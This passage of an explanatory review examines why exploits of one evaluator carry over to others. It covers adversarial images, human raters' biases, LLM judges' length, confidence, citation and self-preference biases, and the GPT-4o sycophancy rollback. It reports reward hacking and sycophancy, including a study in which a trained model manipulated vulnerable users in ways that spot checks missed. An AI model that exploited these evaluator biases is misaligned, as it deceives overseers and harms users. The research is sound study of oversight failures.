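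The two explanations are compatible. Learning the same features from the same data would give networks similar decision boundaries, and Tramèr's two-pixel mark blocked transfer by giving one model a feature that the other could not learn.

### Attacks that work on only one network

Some adversarial examples do not transfer even between near-identical networks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these adversarial bugs and treat them as a separate weakness. They tested each successful attack on four other networks that had the same design and training data as the attacked network but started from different random weights, and counted the attack as a bug if it hardly changed the four networks' combined output.

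By that definition bugs can't transfer, but they also differ from ordinary attacks in other ways. When the team repeated the mislabeled-picture experiment with ordinary attacks, the new networks scored 62.0% with random categories and 33.4% with fixed partners. With attacks built not to transfer, they scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. Bugs were also more fragile. After a random flip, crop, small rotation or shift in colour, ordinary attacks still produced the intended wrong answer 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the attacks built not to transfer reverted to the correct answer.

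Attacks limited to smaller changes were more likely to exploit errors specific to the network they targeted. When an attacker could change each pixel by at most 3 of 255 brightness levels, 39.6% of the successful attacks had little effect on the other four networks. With a limit of 8 levels, the share fell to 0.2%. Harder optimization against one network therefore does not always find errors more specific to that network.

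Attacks can also fail to transfer because of where the attacker applies them. In 2024, teams led by Schaeffer and by Rando each optimized images to make one vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) break its safety rules, and found that the images did not work on other such models. This was surprising because alterations to pictures transfer between classifiers, and adversarial text transfers between language models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain the failure by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to its internal representation, the lists of numbers it computes from the input.

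Suppose two networks give identical answers to every input but encode the input differently inside, so that one's internal numbers are a rotated version of the other's. Any change to the input then has exactly the same effect on both. A change made directly to the first network's internal numbers will point in an unrelated direction in the second. Gupta and colleagues define a transfer ratio of their own, the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first. For a random rotation in H dimensions, its average size is about

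√(2 / πH)

which is roughly 0.012 for 4,096 dimensions, and the second network is as likely to be helped as harmed.

Their experiments mostly fit this explanation. Among ten image classifiers that differed only in random seed, changes to the picture worked about as well on the other networks as on the one they were designed for, while changes to internal layers transferred much less well. Gupta and colleagues suggest that, for the vision-language models they studied, text is the true input and a picture acts more like a change to the model's internal numbers. Adversarial text optimized against two of these models succeeded on 14 others at rates from 0 to 100%, with some sign of better transfer between models built on the same language model. Adversarial images did transfer when the models' internal representations were closely aligned. Whether a picture counts as an internal change is a matter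 of interpretation, but researchers can test whether transfer requires aligned representations.

### Testing the alterations on people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make transfer to people as likely as possible. They computed alterations against ten networks at once and added a layer that blurs the picture much as the human eye does. The alterations were large enough to see, at 32 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. Each of 38 people saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage.

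As a control, the team turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the picture, so that the amount of distortion stayed the same but no longer matched the picture. On two networks that weren't used to compute the alterations, the upright version succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the upside-down version changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

People also made more mistakes with the upright version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, apparently using the same data, and reports that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect was 0.66 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium to large, but it was only about a tenth as big as the effect on unseen networks.

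Extra mistakes could mean that the alteration hid important details. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials where neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. In all three groups of pictures, people chose the category the picture was altered towards more often than chance, which hidden details would not explain. Hidden details may still account for part of the first result. When Veerabadran and colleagues ran the cat-and-dog test on 50 other people without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright alteration and 8.9% with the control.

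Their main experiments avoided the problem by having participants compare two versions of one picture. Participants saw the versions side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given category. In the most telling design, with 389 people, one version of an omelette picture, for example, was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and more like a truck in others. A preference for the sharper or less distorted version could not produce the right answer to both questions.

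People chose the version the networks predicted 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance across the four sizes of alteration. At the smallest size, 2 brightness levels out of 255, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. Measured from the 50% expected by chance, the effect on people was about 6% of the effect on the network. Inattentive participants bring the human figure closer to 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

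The effect on people also depended on which network was used to make the alteration. The team compared a convolutional network with one based on self-attention, a newer design that can relate distant parts of a picture. Both were about 86% accurate on ordinary photographs. When people chose between alterations made with each, they favoured the self-attention version by 10 to 13 points. That network relied more on shape, as people do, and its alterations tended to follow the edges of objects. Equally accurate evaluators can therefore produce exploits that differ in how well they carry over to people.

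Elsayed's team computed its alterations against networks without adversarial training. Ilyas's account implies that alterations computed against networks trained to resist small changes would affect people more. Crawford's experiments offer some visual support for this. Pictures altered to match another picture's representation in a robustly trained network came to resemble the other picture's category, while those altered using an ordinary network still looked like the original.

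Other studies used more obvious images, including patterns that look like television static. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give such an image. This doesn't show that people make the same error, because a person can guess that a machine will call something a cat without believing it is one. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes even this agreement, attributing it largely to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. It reports that agreement fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and the answer options. These objections apply less to the paired pictures, where both versions come from the same photograph, but they are a reason to distrust broad claims that human and machine vision make the same mistakes.

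### How far the comparison with text goes

Optimizers find text exploits differently from these image alterations. An image attacker uses the source network's gradient to decide how to change a picture, and can produce images that no camera would. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection use only the evaluator's scores and find exploits by trial among the model's own outputs. These exploits are usually writing habits that people can recognize, such as a confident tone or a particular layout.

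This probably makes text exploits more likely to transfer than a typical image bug. An exploit that stopped working whenever the wording changed would earn little reward over thousands of varied outputs. Most of Crawford's bugs were similarly fragile and failed after a random crop or flip. Trial-and-error training should therefore favour robust exploits, and in images the robust ones were those that transferred. But a robust exploit can still be specific to one evaluator. For example, a lone "{" often fools one maths judge but almost never fools another.

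Image researchers keep their changes small enough that a picture of a dog still shows a dog, so they can use the original label as the ground truth. Tuning a language model can change every word of an answer, and its quality too, so evaluators of text can't reuse the old answer's label for the new one.

The finding that adversarial images have only small effects on people is the least safe one to apply to tuned answers. People resist altered images partly because they can still plainly see the original subject, such as a dog, and the alteration looks like noise. A tuned answer has no such visible original, so a reader who doesn't already know the right answer may have only the persuasive version to go on.

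## Errors that human raters make together, and errors peculiar to some

People who can't check an answer have to judge it by how well it reads, how sure it sounds, how long it is and whether it agrees with them. These are reasonable guides in ordinary life, because familiar claims are often true, people who know a subject usually sound surer than people who don't, and a long answer often took more work. But most people learn the same associations, so they make the same mistakes when an answer sounds sure or runs long without being any better. In the additive model, such mistakes belong to C, the shared error.

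### Shortcuts that most people take

Checking facts is slow, and raters have little time. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked online crowdworkers to mark errors in pairs of AI answers and told them to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. Workers earned 60p a pair and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two answers and checking both for seven kinds of error. Workers agreed more on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it contained a factual error (0.64).

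Workers' first impressions also affected their other judgments. The team included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet workers marked more factual errors in them.

People are also more likely to believe a statement that is easy to process, a quality psychologists call fluency. The best-known evidence is the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement they have seen before as truer than a new one. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed participants trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. In both, participants rated statements as truer the more often they had seen them.

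Knowing the subject doesn't reliably stop people from relying on fluency when they judge whether a statement is true. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* re-analyses an experiment by Fazio and colleagues in which 39 people judged 176 statements as true or false. Half the statements were true, half were likely to be common knowledge, and half had appeared earlier in the experiment. Participants tended to rely on fluency even when they had the knowledge to judge a statement.

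The effect is also widespread. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* cites studies that found it in people aged 5 to 80. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports it among people whose views the claims contradict. Two raters with opposite opinions could therefore share this error.

Repetition makes statements seem truer, but it is less certain that polish does the same for AI prose. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports that other ways of making a statement easier to process, such as changing its visual contrast, have given mixed results. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that the repetition effect disappears when people focus on accuracy, which suggests that the right instructions could help. But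 Hosking and colleagues explicitly asked their crowdworkers to look for factual errors, and the workers still missed most of them.

### Confident answers and convincing falsehoods

To test whether confidence hides errors, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make five models write cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers to estimate the true error rates.

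| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers found the fewest in them. Crowdworkers reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers and only 9% for assertive ones. If the team used the most common verdict for each answer, as in its first experiment, most workers must have missed the same errors. The researchers concede that their own annotations were not strictly unbiased, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

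Assertiveness also correlated with perceived quality (0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Workers preferred longer answers too, until repetition became a problem. They may have taken length for effort, or the longer answers may have been more useful, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations. Model judges have their own length and confidence biases.

Raters can also prefer a false answer because it is persuasive. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions and generated replies to a user who stated each one. One reply corrected the user and explained why. Another agreed with the user and was selected to be as convincing as possible, using best-of-N sampling with a reward model and 4,096 samples. Five crowdworkers then compared each pair without internet access. They usually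 preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness, and on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

These crowdworkers chose the false reply because they couldn't tell that it was wrong. It did not flatter them, since it was addressed to another person, the user who believed the misconception. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the preferences of more people, but that would do little if most of those people found the misconception convincing.

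### Who prefers to hear agreement

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues studied its origins using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply won. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to win.

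*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared that dataset with Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of an open website, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries. A model graded how strongly each reply endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

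| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right, and much of the overall gap comes from such cases. The bottom row is more worrying, because Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored replies that endorsed invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored replies that didn't. A model tuned on the first group's votes could therefore learn a habit that the second group would mark down. But the three groups saw different conversations and had different instructions, so the gap may come more from the task than from the people.

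The rater's stake in the answer seems to matter a great deal. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a personal conflict and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had already judged that person to be in the wrong, but participants did not know this. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of replies that took their side about 9 to 15% higher than replies that didn't.

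No trait the team measured, including personality and attitudes to AI, significantly changed the size of this effect. This suggests that the preference is common, though it doesn't prove that everyone is equally susceptible. The Reddit members, who had no stake in the conflicts, had reached the opposite verdict on the same behavior. They never saw the chatbot's replies, so this isn't a direct test of transfer. Still, an outsider would probably be a better check on such replies than another user in the same position.

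Even among users, the preference for sycophancy is far from universal. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

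More sycophancy does not always earn higher ratings either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it. The version told to put accuracy first scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the model with no special instructions, but it was the most accurate on a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing false answers, at 81.9% against 59.6%. Making the model more sycophantic than its default did not significantly raise its ratings, and the most sycophantic version's accuracy on that test fell to 8.7%. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's manner. They were also discussing opinions, so they were not choosing between right and wrong answers.

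Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that trust and perceived competence rise and then fall as a reply becomes more validating. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) links an excited manner, but not obsequiousness, with positive perceptions of the AI. Training on user ratings should therefore favor flattery mild enough to pass as warmth, which other users would also be less likely to notice.

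Some errors depend on the rater's attitude. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed AI-suggested labels. Those with more negative views of AI changed more labels and were more accurate overall, even though they also changed more correct labels. Choosing raters who distrust AI might reduce one kind of shared error, but over half of the annotators did not complete the attitude survey.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

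On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that had pleased the users who tested it, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they sometimes favor agreeable replies.

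The new version did more than flatter. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about it:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and they seemed to like it.
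- Some of the expert testers, staff who spend a long time talking to each new model, felt that its behavior was slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

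The exploit evidently worked on the A/B testers, at least on average. They were different people from the users whose feedback had trained the model, but they were also ChatGPT users giving the same kind of ratings, so they were likely to share the original raters' biases. The exploit worked less well on some of the expert testers, who had more time with the model and judged it against OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. The offline evaluations missed the exploit because they did not test for it.

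ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but neither account breaks down their reactions, so it is harder to say how the wider public divided. A/B test averages can also hide a minority who dislike the change, and some users may have enjoyed the flattery at first and tired of it later. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined user discussions about ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in about 9.5% of them, for example about the chatbot validating harmful thoughts. Other users valued the same behavior and compared it to a technique therapists use.

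### Exploits fitted to particular users

A model that can tell users apart can use an exploit that works on only a minority of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from simulated users.

In the main test of targeting, the model acted as a therapist:

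1. A simulated user described a problem, such as gambling or drinking. The model also saw notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep.
2. The model replied, and a second language model playing the user rated the reply from 1 to 10.
3. The team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process.

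Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice. A minority rewarded replies that encouraged their harmful behavior, and the notes on these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The model could target vulnerable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up where half of the users were vulnerable, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, and the model learned to manipulate those who liked red. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

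Suppose a second rater tests the model trained with 2% vulnerable users. She is not one of them, so the model gives her sound advice and she rightly approves of it. In the additive model, the exploit is a feature Y that adds b₂Y to her score. Even if she strongly dislikes that feature, making b₂ strongly negative, Y is zero in every reply she receives, so her dislike never affects her score.

An outside rater who saw one of the manipulative conversations would probably reject it. Williams and colleagues think any outside judge would see that such replies are harmful. The model judges they tried could recognize overt harm of this kind, though they sometimes missed subtler manipulation in other settings. The transfer ratio on these conversations would therefore be close to zero. That figure would be accurate, but it would be reassuring only if someone were actually checking the vulnerable users'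 conversations.

Random spot checks are a weak substitute. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable 2% of users. With 200 conversations the chance falls to about 2%, but a few bad conversations would barely affect an average score. Standard benchmarks are worse because their prompts may contain none of the cues that trigger the behavior. On tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

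Paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then learn only exploits that work on average across the pool of raters. Training on anonymous ratings should therefore favor exploiting errors that raters share, while training on feedback from identifiable users can also teach the model to exploit errors peculiar to some of them. A second rater may never get the chance to catch those. Raters who talk to the model are an exception, since they may reveal enough for it to adapt to them.

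Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad advice. There is some evidence that ordinary models adapt to users more mildly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Adding a conversation with a different user also raised the rate, so part of the effect is not specific to the person asking.

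A more direct test for targeting keeps the request the same and changes only what the model knows about the user. When Williams and colleagues presented the model with two users who differed only in character traits, it gave appropriate advice to one and harmful encouragement to the other.

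## Biases that language-model judges have in common

Model judges take many of the same shortcuts as human raters. To measure a shortcut, researchers have to separate the effect of a feature, such as length, from the effect of quality, usually in one of two ways. They can show a judge two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature, so that an unbiased judge would call a tie. Or they can add the feature to a wrong answer and count how often the judge still picks the right one.

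In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) attached features to wrong answers and tested three judges on 500 questions per feature. One judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was among the strongest models of early 2026, and the other two are open models. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

| Judge | Wrong answer is longer | Wrong answer sounds sure, right one hesitant | Wrong answer cites invented sources |
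|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 92.8% | 51.0% |

There are no figures for the same pairs without the added features, so some of these mistakes may have other causes. The error rates are best read as upper limits on how often each feature misled the judge.

### Length

Length bias is a preference for longer answers that are no better. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested for it with 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, Claude's slight preference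 for shorter answers could be noise, but the gap between Claude and Llama is too large to be. When Soumik cut an answer short, all five judges chose the complete version 88 to 100% of the time, so they could recognize useful length.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including all five that Soumik tested. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict on MT-Bench, a standard set of paired answers, and every correlation was below 0.011. But those answers also differed in content, so a judge that rewards padding could show no correlation if the longer answers were often worse in other ways. Soumik's test is closer to what happens when a model learns to pad. Based on its results, padding that improves Llama's verdict would probably improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's too, but not Claude Sonnet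 4's.

### Confident tone

Confidence bias is a preference for answers that sound certain. To isolate it, researchers change an answer's tone but not its claims. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test that added only phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to answers. Five judges then compared each answer with a reference answer.

As judges, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B penalized hesitant phrases and gave no credit for confident ones, though the wording affected the larger model much less. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form, 90.1% with confident phrases and 47.8% with hesitant ones, while Llama-3-70B accepted 94.8%, 94.4% and 91.8%. Hesitant phrases also reduced the share of wrong answers that Llama-3-8B accepted from 53.2% to 12.8%. Human judges in the same study based their decisions on correctness,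 unlike the crowdworkers Hosking and colleagues hired.

Yin's figures suggest that tone now has little effect on strong judges, at least on factual questions they can probably answer themselves. Tone may matter more when neither answer is wrong. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, made one of two equivalent summaries more assertive and showed the pair to five small open judges. The probability that a judge chose the assertive summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Padding a summary with redundant text had an effect of the same size.

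Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency increased the shift caused by tone to between 8 and 14 points. Making them quote their evidence before scoring reduced the shift to 2 points or less. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences between judges may be due to chance.

### Cited authority

Authority bias is a preference for answers that cite sources or experts, whether or not those sources support the claim. Of the three features in the table, invented citations lowered accuracy the most for Claude and the two open models, and Gemma 4 did no better than chance. When Yin and colleagues warned the judges about authority bias, the judges' accuracy rose to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. This doesn't prove that citations caused all of the earlier errors, because only the wrong answers had citations, and a warned judge could improve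 simply by marking down answers that had them.

Yin and colleagues also had Claude review its own verdicts for bias. It corrected only 28 of the 106 verdicts it had got wrong. In its reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased.

Citations seem to help less when a judge scores one answer at a time. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted plausible citations into answers on nine benchmarks without changing the factual content. Averaged over the benchmarks, the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave rose by about 0.02 on a 10-point scale. Perhaps a citation helps most when it backs a wrong claim that the judge would otherwise doubt, or when two answers are close enough for a small effect to decide between them.

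*VoirDire* (2026) draws on ten judges' scores for answers that GPT-4 had rewritten to include references, and warns that GPT-4 may also have rephrased or expanded the answers. Some of what looks like authority bias could therefore be length bias.

Citations can also mislead models that aren't acting as judges. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) found that citations, real or invented, raised hallucination rates in all seven models they tested. The increase was largest, 3 to 22 points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim, so the harm isn't limited to making falsehoods believable.

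A judge's written explanation is an unreliable guide to its biases. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that labels giving an answer's supposed date or author shifted two judges' verdicts, but that the judges' explanations never mentioned the labels.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor text that it wrote. If GPT-4o overrates an answer only because GPT-4o wrote it, there is no reason to expect Claude to overrate it too. But a judge may favor its own text because that text is familiar or easy for it to predict. Other judges with similar training would then overrate the same answers, so they would partly share the error.

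A strong model's answers often are the best, so researchers have to show that a judge is wrong to prefer its own text before they ask which reading is right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes subtracting an independent "gold" judgment from the score a judge gives itself. *UDA* (2025) compares each judge's rating of its own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers, and reports differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some models evidently underrate themselves.

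*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges from four families of open models all favored their own family's answers, but that a simple measure of this bias can be badly misleading. The models judged one another's answers in pairs 9,312 times. No model judged its own answers, but each family judged answers from its own members. By the simple measure, Qwen 2.5 judges supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, while Yi 1.5 judges showed no such preference. But across the four families, these gaps closely tracked the quality of the answers (a correlation of 0.95). Awuni and colleagues then compared how much support the same answers got from different judges. Qwen's answers got 7.6 points more support from Qwen judges than from the others, and Yi's answers got the same 7.6 points more from Yi judges. The increase for all four families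 was between 3.4 and 8.4 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a subtler objection. The damaging cases are those where a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one, and these arise only on questions that the judge has already failed. A judge that can't solve a problem may well choose badly whoever wrote the answers. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

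self-preference = (chance of choosing its own wrong answer) − (chance of choosing another model's wrong answer)

The control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference found with earlier methods. The result was similar, though noisier, when the comparison included only other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers over right ones with an average probability of 62.0%, about 19 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers.

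This means that judges favor their own answers much less than it seemed, but outputs that fool one judge may still fool others. Subtracting the 19 points implies that Qwen2.5-72B chose other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time on these questions. Other judges are more likely to share an error that doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

A comparison of medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) suggests that real self-preference remains. The paper compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with an outside panel's ranking of the same answer. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the bias, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%. The judge may not be favoring its own writing style, since a model that has learned a false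 medical claim may both write it and accept it when judging.

The best evidence for the familiarity reading comes from Awuni and colleagues, who recorded how predictable each answer was to each judge. A judge gave each token (a word or part of a word) roughly twice the probability when the answer came from a model in its own family. Adjusting for this predictability shrank the family effect by 61%, though this evidence is correlational.

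*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), indirectly supports the idea that the writing itself causes most of the bias. Its judges scored selections instead of generated text, so there was no writing style to recognize. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Labels reading "self" raised scores and labels reading "other" lowered them, regardless of the real source. In the medical study, where judges read full answers, hiding the author made little difference. This contrast fits the idea, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

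The familiarity reading seems better supported, but text that is familiar to one judge may not be familiar to all. Awuni's result shows an error shared within a family of models. We need a comparison across many more models to know whether judges from different companies share errors.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong option. This measure excludes agreement on correct answers, which is high for any two models that are usually right.

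| Dataset | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong options were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Random choice is a weak baseline because question writers deliberately include tempting wrong options. Some answer keys may also be wrong, in which case accurate models would agree on a correct answer that is marked as an error. But if most models choose the same tempting wrong option, they still share an error.

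When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 points in the Hugging Face data and 2.2 in Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points in the Hugging Face data. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for shared company and architecture. In Kim's regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both miss, and this rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Choosing a judge from another company therefore helps less when both judges are strong.

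Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, counting other models' answers as right when they matched its own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was especially large for models from the judge's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, connect similarity to judging more directly. Their measure of similarity is

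κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from their accuracy. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer when each samples an answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy explains, and higher values mean they make more similar mistakes.

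Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The same models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, and those answers were used to measure their accuracy and similarity. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% versus 41%). The pattern also extended to models outside the judge's own family.

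Shared errors may also be becoming more common. Goel and colleagues compared more than 100 open-weight models and found that more capable models were, on average, more similar to other developers' models of the same capability.

Overlapping training data is the most general explanation for these shared biases. Language models learn from much of the same public text, so they probably absorb the same misconceptions and the same associations between style and quality. Ilyas and colleagues gave a similar explanation for adversarial images that fool several networks.

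Training on human preferences can add more errors. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which reward models learned a bias towards length. Judges trained on similar ratings will probably develop similar biases. But Soumik's judges differed widely in how they treated length, so this training does not always produce the same bias.

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can pass on the stronger model's mistakes. If several developers distill from the same model, their judges could be closely related even if they come from different companies and have different architectures. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A common source is one possible explanation. Developers often don't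 disclose what their models were trained on, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributes.

### From a shared bias to an exploit

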